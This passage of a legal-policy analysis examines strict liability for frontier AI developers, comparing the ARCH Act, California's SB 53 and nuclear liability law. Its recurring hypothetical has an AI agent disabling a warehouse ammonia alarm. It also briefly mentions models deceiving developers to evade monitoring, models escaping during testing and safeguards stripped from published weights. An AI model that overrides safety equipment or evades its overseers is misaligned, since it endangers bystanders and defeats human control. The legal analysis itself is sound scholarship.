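Any such list would need regular revision as abilities spread. Under the American Law Institute's latest *Restatement*, an activity in "common usage" can't be abnormally dangerous, and Ramakrishnan expects many developers to have models with dangerous abilities soon. Weil answers that training and deploying frontier models is clearly not common, because it takes enormous computing power. They are partly talking about different models, since a few companies may train the most advanced ones while many others publish or sell models with dangerous abilities. A legislature can avoid the dispute by declaring the activity abnormally dangerous, as the ARCH Act does.

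More seriously, a capability rule misses accidents that require no advanced capability. The agent at the ammonia warehouse changed an alarm setting, which almost any program with access to the controls could have done, so a rule about pathogens and cyberattacks would not help the woman at the bus stop.

### Describing the accident

The law could instead list the events it covers. Mackenzie Arnold, in a statement for the U.S. Senate, recommended strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Arnold compared this with the strict liability Congress created for releases of hazardous chemicals. Courts applying such a list would not have to rank abilities, but the list would leave out disasters that lawmakers did not foresee. The broader mix of criteria that Trout suggests would make it easier to cover unforeseen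 disasters, but he does not settle how to combine the criteria.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, defines "catastrophic risk" by both the amount of harm and the type of event. The law creates no right to sue, but a liability statute could easily borrow the definition, which is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It covers the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property loss. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human supervision, or evade the control of its developer or user.

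Nuclear law has a similar two-part test. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), an event is an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" only if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, finds that a substantial amount of radiation or radioactive material escaped the site and that it has caused, or is likely to cause, substantial damage outside. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Criterion II* (1968) sets out how much damage counts as substantial.

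| | ARCH Act | SB 53 | Extraordinary nuclear occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 deaths or 500 substantial injuries | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | 5 deaths or hospitalizations |
| Property | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | $5 million in total, $2.5 million for one person, or $5,000 each for 50 people if the total reaches $1 million |
| Period | One event or twelve months for people; twelve months for property | One incident | One event |
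| Type of event | Any; major infrastructure disruption qualifies without a minimum loss | Weapons help, unsupervised crime, or evading control | Substantial radiation or radioactive material off site |
| Consequence | Strict liability | Planning and reporting duties | Operators lose their fault-based defenses |

The Commission makes one finding that covers all the victims, and any affected person can petition for it. This part of the nuclear scheme is worth copying because an AI agency that made such findings would spare the widow from proving ninety-nine other deaths. Drafters should be more careful about copying the deadline, because if the Commission publishes a request for information and makes no finding within ninety days, the accident doesn't qualify unless the Commission has extended the time.

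The two-part test for an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" excluded the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979 and many residents fled. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission made that decision in April 1980, according to its *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000). Payments eventually passed $70 million, mostly for evacuation costs, but financial damage alone never meets the test. Companies in the industry later argued that the accident hadn't been serious enough to qualify.

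The Commission had trouble applying its own criteria. Medical tests for radiation injury were inconclusive, and it was hard to estimate quickly how much business or property value people had lost. In 1985 it proposed using counts that officials could make soon after an accident, such as the number of evacuated residents or unemployed workers, and lowering the radiation threshold from a whole-body dose of 20 rem to 5 rem. It abandoned the plan in 2000, twenty-one years after residents had petitioned for a change. By then it believed it could estimate financial losses in time, and that a 5 rem threshold would include releases unlikely to make anyone detectably ill.

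For AI, a sensible boundary would combine SB 53's single-incident requirement with a list of event types and an official finding. California's three event types don't clearly cover an honest accident like the ammonia leak, so the list needs at least one more, such as "disabling or overriding safety equipment." The damage measures should be figures an agency can count within weeks, such as hospital admissions or homes without power. The dollar amounts should rise with inflation, unlike the nuclear amounts, which still date from 1968.

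### The hundredth death

Any numerical threshold treats nearly identical victims differently. Under the ARCH Act, victims' families must prove fault or find some other basis for a claim if an accident kills 99 people, but not if it kills 100. If each death is worth $10 million in damages and the families have a 40 percent chance of proving fault, the developer expects to pay $396 million for 99 deaths and $1 billion for 100. The hundredth death adds $604 million, so the developer would have good reason to spend heavily on disputing a single death, for example by arguing that an elderly victim died of heart disease.

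This cutoff probably affects safety less than fairness. A developer choosing its precautions doesn't know whether a future accident would kill 99 people or 100, so it has little reason to aim for a toll just below the cutoff. But after an accident, families would fight over the death count. The ARCH Act's twelve-month total would make this worse, because a family could lose a negligence case in March and the hundredth victim could die in November. The Act does not address whether that family could sue again.

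An intermediate tier could reduce the jump in liability at the hundredth death. The Future of Life Institute (2024) earlier proposed that courts presume negligence for advanced models just below its threshold for strict liability, leaving the developer to prove that it took care. Its tiers depended on capability, but the same approach works for tiers based on the number of deaths. If the presumption applied from the tenth death onward and raised the families' chances of winning to 70 percent, 99 deaths would cost the developer $693 million. The jump at the hundredth death would shrink from $604 million to $307 million, but there would be a new $34 million jump at the tenth.

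A sliding scale would remove the jump. For example, for each death above 50, every family could recover another 2 percent of its losses without proving fault, up to the full amount at 100 deaths. If 99 people died, each family would recover 98 percent this way and would have to prove negligence to get the rest. But every family would have two claims, and the scale doesn't work with exclusive liability, because a law cannot partly bar a family from suing the warehouse.

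The institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), could also help people whose harms fall below the line. It would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, so a victim could sue over a defect in the model. That would settle whether software is a product, but the victim would still have to prove the defect. Of these options, a presumption of negligence is the most practical, because courts know how to use one and it helps families without requiring them to sue under two rules at once.

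### Which harms to include

Criminal misuse is the hardest harm to decide whether to cover, because covering it makes the developer liable for someone else's crime. Ordinary negligence law sometimes does the same. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which Ramakrishnan cites, Florida's supreme court held that an organization that keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. Some people in the AI industry think the developer of a general-purpose model should never be liable for how others use it, a position Ramakrishnan calls indefensible.

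The ARCH Act doesn't mention misuse. It makes a developer liable for all catastrophic harm "caused by" its model, which leaves courts to decide whether a model caused what a terrorist did with it. California's wording is better. Under it, a developer would be liable if its model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon or carried out a cyberattack on its own, but not because the model taught a future criminal to program. The developer also wouldn't be liable for harm by a criminal who used the model as an assistant and directed every step. That gap is worth accepting to keep the same assistance available to defenders.

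Strict liability is easier to justify when a model is stolen, a case products liability doesn't cover. A stolen copy gives the developer's customers no answers, so the main argument against strict liability for misuse, that it discourages useful answers, doesn't apply. Making the developer pay therefore discourages little besides poor security. Arnold suggested considering either strict liability for the malicious use of stolen models or a duty to keep the weights secure. The advantage of strict liability is that a jury would not need to decide how much security is reasonable against a foreign intelligence service. Developers will argue that no company can keep out a determined state, but if that is true, they should take it into account when they decide whether to build the model.

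The ARCH Act may treat theft more harshly than publication. A developer that publishes its weights is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of the release, and no such limits appear for a developer whose weights are stolen. If courts read the publication clause as a limit on the general rule, a company would owe less after giving its model to everyone than after losing it to one thief. (Who pays when another company has modified the model is a separate question.)

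A rule should also cover models that a developer uses only internally, since nobody else is to blame for the harm they cause. Ramakrishnan reports that developers use their best models this way to speed up AI research and to monitor other models. They might also use them to trade on financial markets. California's SB 53 has safer wording than the ARCH Act because it covers "development, storage, use, or deployment". The ARCH Act declares the "development, training, and release" of frontier models abnormally dangerous, and a defendant could argue that running a finished model inside the company is none of those things.

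Purely financial losses are harder to deal with. If a model shut down a power grid for three days, a supermarket's frozen food might spoil, a factory might stand idle, and a trucking firm might lose a week's income because the factory had nothing to ship. The trucking firm would have suffered pure economic loss, meaning lost money without injury to a person or damage to the claimant's own property. American courts often refuse to compensate such losses in negligence cases. Ramakrishnan notes that this rule could complicate a claim by a bank customer whose money was stolen by a hacker.

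Excluding every financial loss would make the rule nearly useless for cyberattacks, which can cause enormous losses without physically damaging anything. Nuclear regulations offer a compromise by covering the cost of restoring property, the loss of its use, and the cost of sensible protective measures. SB 53 adds intangible property, which should include erased data and might include stolen funds. These categories can cover the supermarket, the factory and the bank customer, if "loss of use" includes property that the outage made unusable but didn't damage. They leave out the trucking firm, which is a little arbitrary, but if the truckers could claim, their suppliers could too, and no insurer could estimate where the chain would end.

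A statute should separate the losses that count toward its threshold from the losses the developer must pay. In nuclear law, the $5 million damage threshold only helps determine whether the operator loses its defenses. A trucking firm's losses from a blackout could likewise count toward the catastrophe threshold even if the firm couldn't recover them.

Trout departs most clearly from nuclear law on near misses. He would include an event that "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses, but the nuclear waivers do not apply if there is no damage. If an engineer unplugs a model just before it poisons a city's water, nobody has an injury to sue over, so a compensation rule has no effect. SB 53 requires developers to report some near misses within fifteen days. For example, a developer must report that a model deceived it to evade monitoring, if the deception happened outside a test designed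 to provoke such behavior and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Trout's wording matters when a near miss hurts a few people, as at the bus stop. Courts would need some way to measure what could have happened, and the first part of the nuclear test has one. A radiation dose counts if someone outside the plant could have received it, even if nobody did. An agency could similarly calculate how much ammonia would have reached the stadium if the wind had shifted. For a software attack it could look at which systems the model had gained control of. (Weil's proposal on "nearly catastrophic" disasters, the subject of AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), also raises the separate matter of punitive damages.)

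### Connecting the injury to the model

Even after an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, the operator can dispute the claimant's injury, its cause, and the amount of damages. An AI developer could dispute the same points. A claimant would have to prove that she would not have been hurt without the model (but-for cause) and that the connection between the model and her injury is close enough for liability to be fair (proximate cause).

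If an AI agent silenced an alarm and a leak then harmed someone, the victim wouldn't have to explain why the agent silenced it. A log of the agent's commands, together with an engineer's evidence that the alarm would have prevented the leak, could be enough. Ramakrishnan argues that courts can decide cases about AI without understanding how it works, just as they decide cases about human error without understanding the brain, though some scholars fear that AI is too opaque for courts.

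Proximate cause is harder to prove when somebody else makes a mistake after the model does. If the night crew noticed that the alarm was off and went home anyway, the developer might argue that the crew's decision was the legal cause of the leak. Under exclusive liability, that argument could leave the woman with nobody to sue. Nuclear insurance wording published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission prevents this by waiving any defense based on "unforeseeable intervening causes", including another person's conduct and acts of God. An AI statute could copy that waiver for mistakes by integrators, deployers and users. It should keep narrower wording for deliberate crimes, or the waiver would make the developer liable for all the misuse that the drafter had decided to exclude.

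Misuse cases are difficult for a different reason: the criminal may have had alternatives. If three companies sell models that can help design the same weapon, each can argue that without its model he would have used one of the others. A literal but-for test could then excuse all three. SB 53 has language that avoids this result. The model must "materially contribute" to the harm, and the law excludes information that was publicly available in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore cite a textbook as an alternative source, but not a competitor's chatbot. That is the right distinction, because a developer can't do anything about the textbook, and letting each company avoid liability by citing its rivals' models would leave none of them with a reason to be careful.

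Several models may also contribute to the same harm. If attackers need one model to find a flaw in a hospital's network and another to exploit it, both are but-for causes, and the two developers could be jointly and severally liable. The ARCH Act provides for this kind of joint liability among developers in the same "chain of development", as when one company builds on another's model, but it does not clearly cover unrelated models used together in a customer's software.

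Sometimes victims can't tell which model the attackers used. American courts faced a similar problem with DES, a drug that many companies made and that injured the daughters of women who had taken it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's supreme court allowed claims against manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. For a $200 million attack, developers with 60, 30 and 10 percent of the market would pay $120 million, $60 million and $20 million. But models, unlike the pills, aren't essentially interchangeable, so the largest developer might pay the most despite having the best safeguards.

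Dividing liability by market share would work better if a developer could avoid paying by producing logs that showed no sign of the attack. If the largest company did so, the other two could divide the loss three to one. This would give developers a reason to keep good records, an incentive that strict liability otherwise weakens. A company that had published its weights would have no complete logs and would often remain liable. The rule would therefore also reduce the advantage that company gets from being hard to trace.

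Many of these cases will depend on whether victims can get access to the developer's records. The Future of Life Institute (2026) defends the ARCH Act partly by arguing that victims "can't prove what they can't see". That is true of causation as well as fault, and removing the fault requirement does not give victims access to the records. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes European reforms and proposals that address this lack of information by shifting parts of the burden of proof to developers and deployers. The European Union never adopted its proposed AI Liability Directive, but it revised its Product Liability Directive.

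An American statute could require developers to preserve logs after a serious incident and let a judge order their disclosure, with limits to protect other users' conversations. If a developer destroyed or failed to keep required logs, the court could presume that its model caused the harm. The order would also have to cover the integrator and the warehouse, since they may hold the best evidence. Exclusive liability would help a little, because companies that the woman can't sue have less reason to withhold evidence from her.

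Strict liability could make these tools more important, because courts often forgive weak evidence of causation when a defendant has plainly been careless. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a captain refused to turn back for a sailor who had gone overboard and whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. No one could show that a search would have saved him, yet a federal appeals court held the shipowner liable. Ramakrishnan thinks victims of AI will often need this kind of leniency. If they no longer have to prove carelessness, judges might stop extending it and dismiss more cases for lack of causation, though he calls this speculative. Plaintiffs could still offer evidence of carelessness to win leniency, but then courts would be back to holding trials about fault. A statutory presumption would avoid that.

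### The remaining defenses

The Price-Anderson Act is a good model for the list of defenses. It permits waivers of defenses based on the operator's fault, the claimant's conduct, and charitable or governmental immunity. Claimants also get at least three years to sue after they knew, or reasonably could have known, of their injury and its cause. Operators keep the two defenses that Trout would preserve for AI developers, against claimants who wrongfully caused the accident or failed to limit their losses. They can also contest claims for intentionally self-inflicted injuries.

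The ARCH Act gives victims six years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the injury. Contract terms that require arbitration or limit liability have no effect, which mainly helps users, since bystanders have not signed a contract. A developer cannot defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design, which might otherwise be the most tempting defense in an AI case.

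The Act does not list the defenses developers can still raise. Because it declares frontier development an abnormally dangerous activity "within the meaning of the common law", developers would probably try to raise any defense that their state's common law allows, including the claimant's own carelessness or her decision to accept a known risk. The available defenses could therefore differ from state to state for victims of the same accident. A drafter can prevent this by listing the permitted defenses in the statute.

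## Choosing the responsible firm

Trout would make the developer pay because he considers it the least-cost avoider. Making anyone else liable would mean spending more on the same protection, or charging a firm for losses it could not prevent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which takes the least-cost avoider principle from Shavell, warns that if several parties can each reduce the harm, any party that faces no liability will take too little care. This matters for an exclusive rule because it makes only the developer liable to third parties.

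At least four parties could have prevented the ammonia leak. The developer could have trained its model never to disable safety equipment. The integrator could have denied the agent permission to change alarm settings. The warehouse could have installed a second alarm that no software could reach, and the shift manager could have read the list of changes the agent had made.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it can insure |
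|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own test results and, if it hosts the model, how customers use it | Training, safeguards, access, and whether to release the model | Large losses, though one fault could bring claims from everywhere at once |
| Integrator | The tools and permissions it connects, but not how the model was trained | Instructions, permissions, and testing of the finished agent | Often only small losses, if it is a start-up |
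| Deployer | Its own site, staff and neighbors | Where to use the agent, backup equipment, supervision | The ordinary accidents of its trade |
| User | The task and the immediate result | The instructions, and whether to step in | Very little |

No party in the table has all the relevant information. Users best understand what they will use a model for, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out, but they may not know about faults that companies further up the supply chain have already found. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon" for how little companies can see beyond the firms they have contracts with. For example, the developer may not know that its model runs the warehouse's refrigeration equipment, and the warehouse may not know who developed the model.

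For this one warehouse, the integrator probably had the cheapest precaution, because it only had to change a permission. But one fix by the developer protects everybody. Suppose retraining the model costs $5 million and restricting permissions costs each integrator $20,000. Restricting permissions would cost $2 million in total if 100 companies have built such agents, but $20 million if 1,000 have, and some of them would forget. In that case the developer should retrain the model. When a model escapes during testing, there is no integrator or deployer, so the developer is plainly the right choice.

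### When one firm's care depends on another's

How much the choice of liable firm matters depends on how the firms' precautions interact. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, compare two extreme cases, one in which care by either of two firms is enough and one in which care by one firm achieves nothing unless the other is careful too. They assume that a court can't tell which firm was careless.

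Suppose first that care by either firm alone would cut the chance of a $10 million injury from 3 percent to 1 percent, saving $200,000 in expected harm. Care would cost the integrator $120,000 and the developer $150,000. If a court splits the damages equally, care saves each firm only $100,000, so neither firm takes care. If the integrator alone is liable, it spends the $120,000. The outcome is nearly as good if the developer alone is liable, because it will either spend $150,000 itself or pay the integrator a little less than that to take care.

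The argument for naming one firm in advance, even if it is sometimes the wrong one, is strong, but it depends on the two firms being able to bargain. Buiten and colleagues envisage an agreement that moves liability to whichever firm can prevent the harm more cheaply. The ARCH Act would partly prevent such agreements. It would void any contract that requires another company to indemnify (reimburse) a frontier developer for liability under the Act. Tsalidis's reason is that developers use these contracts to pass liability to firms with little ability to test the model. The developer could still pay the integrator to take precautions and inspect the results, but it could not use an indemnity to make the integrator pay for failing to take those precautions.

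Bargaining works less well when preventing harm requires care from both firms. If the developer is solely liable and the integrator has no reason to be careful, the developer's spending on care achieves nothing. If the developer passes part of the liability to the integrator by contract, each firm bears only part of the loss, so both take too little care. Making each firm pay the full damages would fix their incentives, but the victim would collect twice.

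Buiten and colleagues offer a way around this. Suppose an accident that does €1 million of harm has a 3 percent chance of happening when both firms are careful and a 5 percent chance when either is careless. Carelessness adds €20,000 of expected harm. If a court finds after an accident that the risk was 5 percent, it makes each firm pay €400,000. A firm considering being careless then expects to pay 5 percent of €400,000, or €20,000, which equals the expected harm its carelessness would add. But the victim receives only €800,000, and the court has to know both probabilities, which nobody knows for a rare catastrophe involving a frontier model.

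They expect cases where care by several parties is essential to be especially common in high-risk settings. Their example is a self-driving car, which needs both reliable sensors and sound software. This is a difficulty for Trout's rule, which applies only to the highest risks. The rule would work best if developers could make access to a model depend on precautions they can check, such as an integrator's test records.

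### How autonomy changes the user's share

Trout cites Buiten and colleagues for the view that users matter less as models become more autonomous, or as developers come to know more than users about the risks. In their 2022 working paper, they argue the point about autonomy in prose, separately from the equations. They reason that someone who can reasonably expect a device to run by itself has no duty to watch it, and need only use and maintain it properly. *Product liability for defective AI* (Buiten 2024) addresses information more directly. It proposes that the legal standard for a defect should reflect how aware the producer and the user each are of a risk, and how much control each has over it.

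Neither point leads Buiten and colleagues to exclusive liability. They would keep owners and users liable because these parties decide where to use an AI system, have to keep it updated, and benefit from it. They also think that making producers pay for all harm from autonomous systems would burden them too heavily, given the benefits such systems bring to other people. (Google, Vodafone, the European Commission and the consumer organization BEUC gave support or input to the report on which Buiten and colleagues based the article.)

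Tying liability to autonomy also creates a practical problem, because producers could avoid liability by declining to call their products fully autonomous and filling the manuals with instructions to supervise them. Trout's rule avoids this problem, since a warning in a manual would not move liability to the warehouse.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) provides the formal analysis of supervision that the earlier paper lacks. In its model, an expert such as a surgeon asks an AI system whether to attempt a risky procedure. The system sometimes hallucinates, giving a plausible answer based on false information. The expert can pay to check the answer, but this catches only some hallucinations. If the procedure goes wrong, the patient is harmed and the expert's reputation may suffer.

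If the expert is liable, she checks the system's answers only when checking is worth the effort, and chooses the right procedure given what she knows. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because buyers can't see that spending and so won't pay more for it. If the developer is liable, it has a reason to invest in accuracy, but the expert may check too little because somebody else will pay for a mistake. She may also avoid using the system if she expects that she won't bother to check its answers and fears for her reputation.

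De Chiara and colleagues find that the expert should be liable only when her checking is critical, and that the developer should be liable once the technology is accurate enough to do without it. The same reasoning favors developer liability for agents that act faster than anyone can review their actions. Each party's care can also weaken the other's incentive to take care. If the expert checks every favorable answer and catches half the hallucinations, the developer's return on extra accuracy falls by half, since fewer of its mistakes lead to harm. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) model how the maker and the user of an advisory algorithm share liability, and find that investment in accuracy can be too low or too high.

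The case for developer liability in De Chiara and colleagues' model depends on buyers being unable to observe how much the developer invested. They contrast this with a 2005 paper by Hay and Spier, in which buyers can see how safe a product is. In that paper, making users solely liable works if they can afford to pay, and if they can't, the manufacturer may need to cover the shortfall. Reliable outside testing would therefore weaken this argument for developer liability, but a warehouse that can't pay for a catastrophe would still be a poor choice of liable firm.

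### Developers and the firms that adapt their models

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) replaces the expert with a specialist company that modifies the model. A developer makes the model safe to some level, the specialist raises that level, and the two share revenue that rises with the safety of the final product. The paper studies minimum safety standards, not liability, but its result shows the danger of putting all the responsibility on the specialist.

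Suppose the developer and the specialist share revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in $4 million, and a firm that adds *s* units spends *s*² million dollars. Each firm then maximizes its profit by adding one unit, for a total of two. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to ensure that the product has at least 1.8 units in total. The developer can add nothing, because the specialist must then supply all 1.8 units. The developer's profit rises from $3 million to $3.6 million, while the specialist's falls from $3 million to $360,000, which is still enough to keep it in business. The regulation has reduced the product's safety from 2 units to 1.8.

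Standards for both firms did best in their analysis, while standards for the developer alone could fall short of the highest safety levels. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no backfiring effect in a model with several competing adapters, but finds that the developer may invest too little. The developer's safety work helps every adapter, but the developer recovers only part of that value through the fees it negotiates. Competition, by contrast, leads the adapters to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits.

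Tsoy assumes that only the adapting firms pay for accidents, and reports similar results when the developer is liable too. The model covers common errors, such as bad advice from a travel agency's chatbot, but not catastrophes. Its main measure of welfare doesn't directly count harm to consumers or third parties. It shows that developers can underinvest even when their customers want safer AI, but it can't determine how large a developer's liability to third parties should be.

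Together, these models support making the developer liable for much of the harm, but none of them supports exempting every other firm from liability. The argument for that exemption depends on factors the models mostly leave out, such as the cost of litigation and the limited supply of insurance.

### Paying first and settling afterward

The main European alternative holds a single party strictly liable instead of trying to identify the least-cost avoider in each accident. Bertolini (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, proposed strict liability for whichever party is best able to control and manage a technology's risks, as a "single entry point for litigation". Bertolini (2025), under the same title, applies the idea to high-risk AI systems and places liability on a single "operator", the party that controls the system and benefits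 economically from its use. The operator pays the victim, then recovers some of the money from other companies in the supply chain.

In the ammonia case, the operator would most naturally be the warehouse, which runs the agent and saves on electricity. Bertolini would also accept liability for the "provider" and the "deployer", as defined in the EU's AI Act. These would probably be the integrator, which put the refrigeration system on the market, and the warehouse. Under either version, the frontier developer would usually pay only if another company sought reimbursement from it.

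Bertolini's reason is that victims need a defendant they can identify. Several companies may have contributed to an accident in ways that are expensive to work out, and several liability rules may apply to them at once. The woman at the bus stop knows the ammonia came from the warehouse, so under this scheme she could claim against the warehouse and leave it and its insurer to argue with the software companies. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Colorado took nearly the opposite approach in 2026 with a law that divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases.

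Bertolini cares more about compensation than prevention, and finds no evidence that Europe's 1985 Product Liability Directive led companies to invest more in safety. If liability never affects safety, there is little reason to use the least-cost-avoider test. But Bertolini also reports that few victims sued under the Directive and fewer won. Companies could mostly ignore it, so its record tells us little about how they would respond to a serious prospect of paying.

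The proposal suits ordinary accidents better than catastrophes. If the cloud of ammonia injured ten thousand people, the warehouse might run out of money long before it could recover anything from the developer, and its contract might limit what it could recover. For harm on that scale, the company that pays first must have enough money or insurance. Both approaches make the developer liable for harm a model causes during the developer's internal use, because the developer is then also the operator.

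### When another company changes the model

Several companies may work on the same model, so a rule that holds "the developer" liable has to cover such cases. The ARCH Act makes all the frontier developers in a model's "chain of development" jointly and severally liable. The chain includes companies that made a base model, fine-tuned it, or released its weights, unless their part was too remote for any reasonable jury to consider it a proximate cause. A developer that pays damages can seek contribution from the others, based on how much each one's work contributed to the harm.

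Suppose a hospital group fine-tunes a model by training it further on the group's records to recommend drug doses. The training damages the model's safeguards, and more than a hundred patients die from bad recommendations. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that this kind of damage can happen by accident. The paper suggests that fine-tuning may break the causal link between the original developer and the harm, and urges companies that customize a model to invest in safety themselves instead of relying on its original safeguards.

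Who could have prevented the deaths most easily depends on where the fine-tuning happened. If the hospital used the developer's servers, the developer could have run standard safety tests before the new version went live, as it could for every other customer. If the hospital downloaded the weights, only the hospital could have tested the result. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a principle that fits this distinction, under which each participant is responsible for the layers of a system it controls. The paper also notes that the EU's AI Act treats a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider.

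The hospital would not be liable under the ARCH Act in either situation. The Act's list of companies in the chain includes "any developer that conducted material fine-tuning", but the chain consists only of frontier developers, and a hospital is not one. The original developer would have to pay unless it persuaded the court that its own contribution was too remote. This is tolerable because the Act's exemption applies only to liability under the Act itself, so the hospital could still face ordinary claims such as negligence. An exclusive rule that barred those claims would need an exception for a company that modifies a model outside the developer's control, and would have to require that company to carry insurance.

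Distillation makes it harder to choose the responsible firm. A company distills a model by training a new one on its answers, which can transfer much of its ability at far lower cost. The ARCH Act puts the developer of the original model in the chain whether or not it agreed to the distillation. A rival could therefore send a model millions of questions through ordinary accounts, train a copy without safeguards, and leave the original developer liable for what the copy does. If the rival used too little computation to count as a frontier developer, the original developer might be the only company liable under the Act.

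A firm that distills another developer's model should be liable for harm the resulting model causes, whatever the firm's size. The original developer should be liable only if it licensed the distillation or knowingly allowed it. Holding a developer strictly liable makes sense when its weights are stolen, because that discourages little besides poor security. Distillation, however, uses the answers that the developer sells to all its customers. The developer can look for suspicious accounts, but it could stop distillation completely only by giving every customer less useful answers.

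An agent built on models from two developers raises a different problem. Suppose one company's model plans the refrigeration schedule and another's carries out the commands. The first model produces a plan that silences the alarm and relies on a later safety check. The second carries out the plan without checking it, treating it as already approved. Each model may have passed its developer's tests, and each developer may be unaware that the other is involved. But the integrator chose both models and is the only company that could have tested them together.

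A rule that holds only developers liable is weakest when an integrator combines two developers' systems and the combination causes harm. Making the developers jointly and severally liable would protect the victim, but dividing the damages between them would not enable either to test the combination. The law could at least require the integrator to test it, with a penalty for failing to do so, even if the victim's claim goes to the developers.

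### Published weights

A developer that publishes its weights gives up nearly every means of control in the table. It cannot withdraw the model or correct a fault in copies that others hold. People remove safeguards often enough that *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a study of modified models on public download sites, could include versions trained on harmful data or altered to stop them refusing requests. The developer's useful precautions therefore all come before release. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, look for safeguards that are difficult to remove, or decide not to publish.

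The ARCH Act makes a developer strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by its published model or any model derived from it. A developer could hardly claim that it didn't foresee someone removing the safeguards. It could argue that it didn't foresee more surprising changes, such as a later training method that gives an old model new abilities. A jury would then have to decide what a sensible company would have predicted, which brings back some of the inquiry into fault that strict liability is supposed to avoid.

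Insurers can handle a five-year limit more easily than liability with no time limit, but the five-year limit has no connection to how dangerous the model is. If a developer publishes a model in January 2027 and someone uses a copy in an attack in February 2032, the developer can argue that the Act's limit has passed, even though the model hasn't changed. The best justification for the limit is that defenses should improve as newer models overtake the old one. That is more plausible for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, so a legislature could reasonably set a longer period for biological weapons.

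Strict liability is also most likely to block something useful when the release is open, because a developer that gives a model away captures very little of its value. Suppose publishing a model earns the developer $20 million in other business, benefits everybody else by $300 million, and causes $100 million of expected catastrophic harm. Society would gain $220 million, but the developer would lose $80 million under strict liability, so it keeps the model on its own servers. If the expected harm were $400 million, withholding the model would be right. The developer makes the same choice in both cases, so the public can't infer from it which harm figure is correct.

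To protect harmless releases, independent testers could test the model with its safeguards removed, since somebody will remove them. If even this version could not give meaningful help with the covered harms, the statute could exempt the release or require less insurance. The testers should also try training the model further, because a model that looks harmless at publication may need only a little more training to become dangerous.

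### Small and foreign developers

The ARCH Act puts its training threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in brackets so that each legislature can choose its own number. A company that has crossed the threshold counts as a frontier developer only if it also develops, maintains or controls a frontier model, which the Act defines as one that works across at least two areas of human thinking and could cause catastrophic harm. The definitions don't require the large training run to have produced the harmful model. A company that once crossed the threshold would therefore be liable for a catastrophe caused by a small, cheap model it also makes, while a start-up with an equally dangerous small model and no large training run would not be liable.

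Making only frontier developers liable helps small developers in the short run, because they are exempt even if they build on a larger company's model. Investors are also exempt unless they have day-to-day authority over developing or releasing models, so a small company that grows can still raise money. But frontier developers would probably charge their customers more to cover insurance, and might refuse to serve those whose work involves infrastructure or biology. Trout accepts that liability makes it harder for new companies to enter the market, citing research predicting that the industry will produce natural monopolies anyway. That argument is less convincing for companies that adapt published models, because they don't need to pay for a frontier training run.

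The threshold will also become a worse guide to danger as training becomes more efficient and distillation spreads. A company could sell a model just below the threshold with much the same abilities as one above it. A lower threshold would cover more of the dangerous models, but also many harmless ones. A sensible compromise would keep the computation test, because it is easy to check, and let an agency add models whose abilities it has tested.

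The Act's text gives foreign developers no advantage. It applies if a resident of the state suffers the harm, if any part of the harm happens there, or if someone can obtain or use the model from within the state. The last condition covers almost any model available on the internet. But a court would still need jurisdiction over the foreign developer, and victims would need assets they could seize.

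Suppose a foreign company publishes a base model, an American frontier developer fine-tunes it, and the fine-tuned model causes $3 billion of harm. A court assigns 60 percent of the responsibility to the foreign company. The victims can collect the full $3 billion from the American developer, which then has to seek $1.8 billion from the foreign company and may never get it. American frontier developers would therefore think carefully before building on a model whose maker they couldn't sue. A warehouse software firm wouldn't have this worry, because the Act exempts it. It might prefer the foreign model, which would be cheaper if its maker carried no insurance.

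European law has long dealt with a similar problem in ordinary goods. Buiten and colleagues explain that the 1985 Product Liability Directive makes a business that imports a product responsible in the same way as its producer. An American statute could treat a company that hosts or sells a foreign frontier model as its developer, unless the real developer has accepted the jurisdiction of American courts and shown that it is insured. This rule would cover the cloud companies and resellers through which most businesses would use such a model, though not someone who downloads the weights directly from abroad. Those companies are well placed to refuse to offer the model until its developer is insured.

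## Writing the exclusivity clause

A legislature that makes the developer pay must also decide what happens to claims against everyone else. In the ammonia case, it would have to decide whether the woman can sue the warehouse, whether the developer can recover money from the integrator after paying her, and whether the developer's contracts can pass the cost to its customers. Drafters of nuclear law have answered these questions in several ways since 1957, so there are existing clauses to copy or avoid.

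### Whom the clause protects, and from which claims

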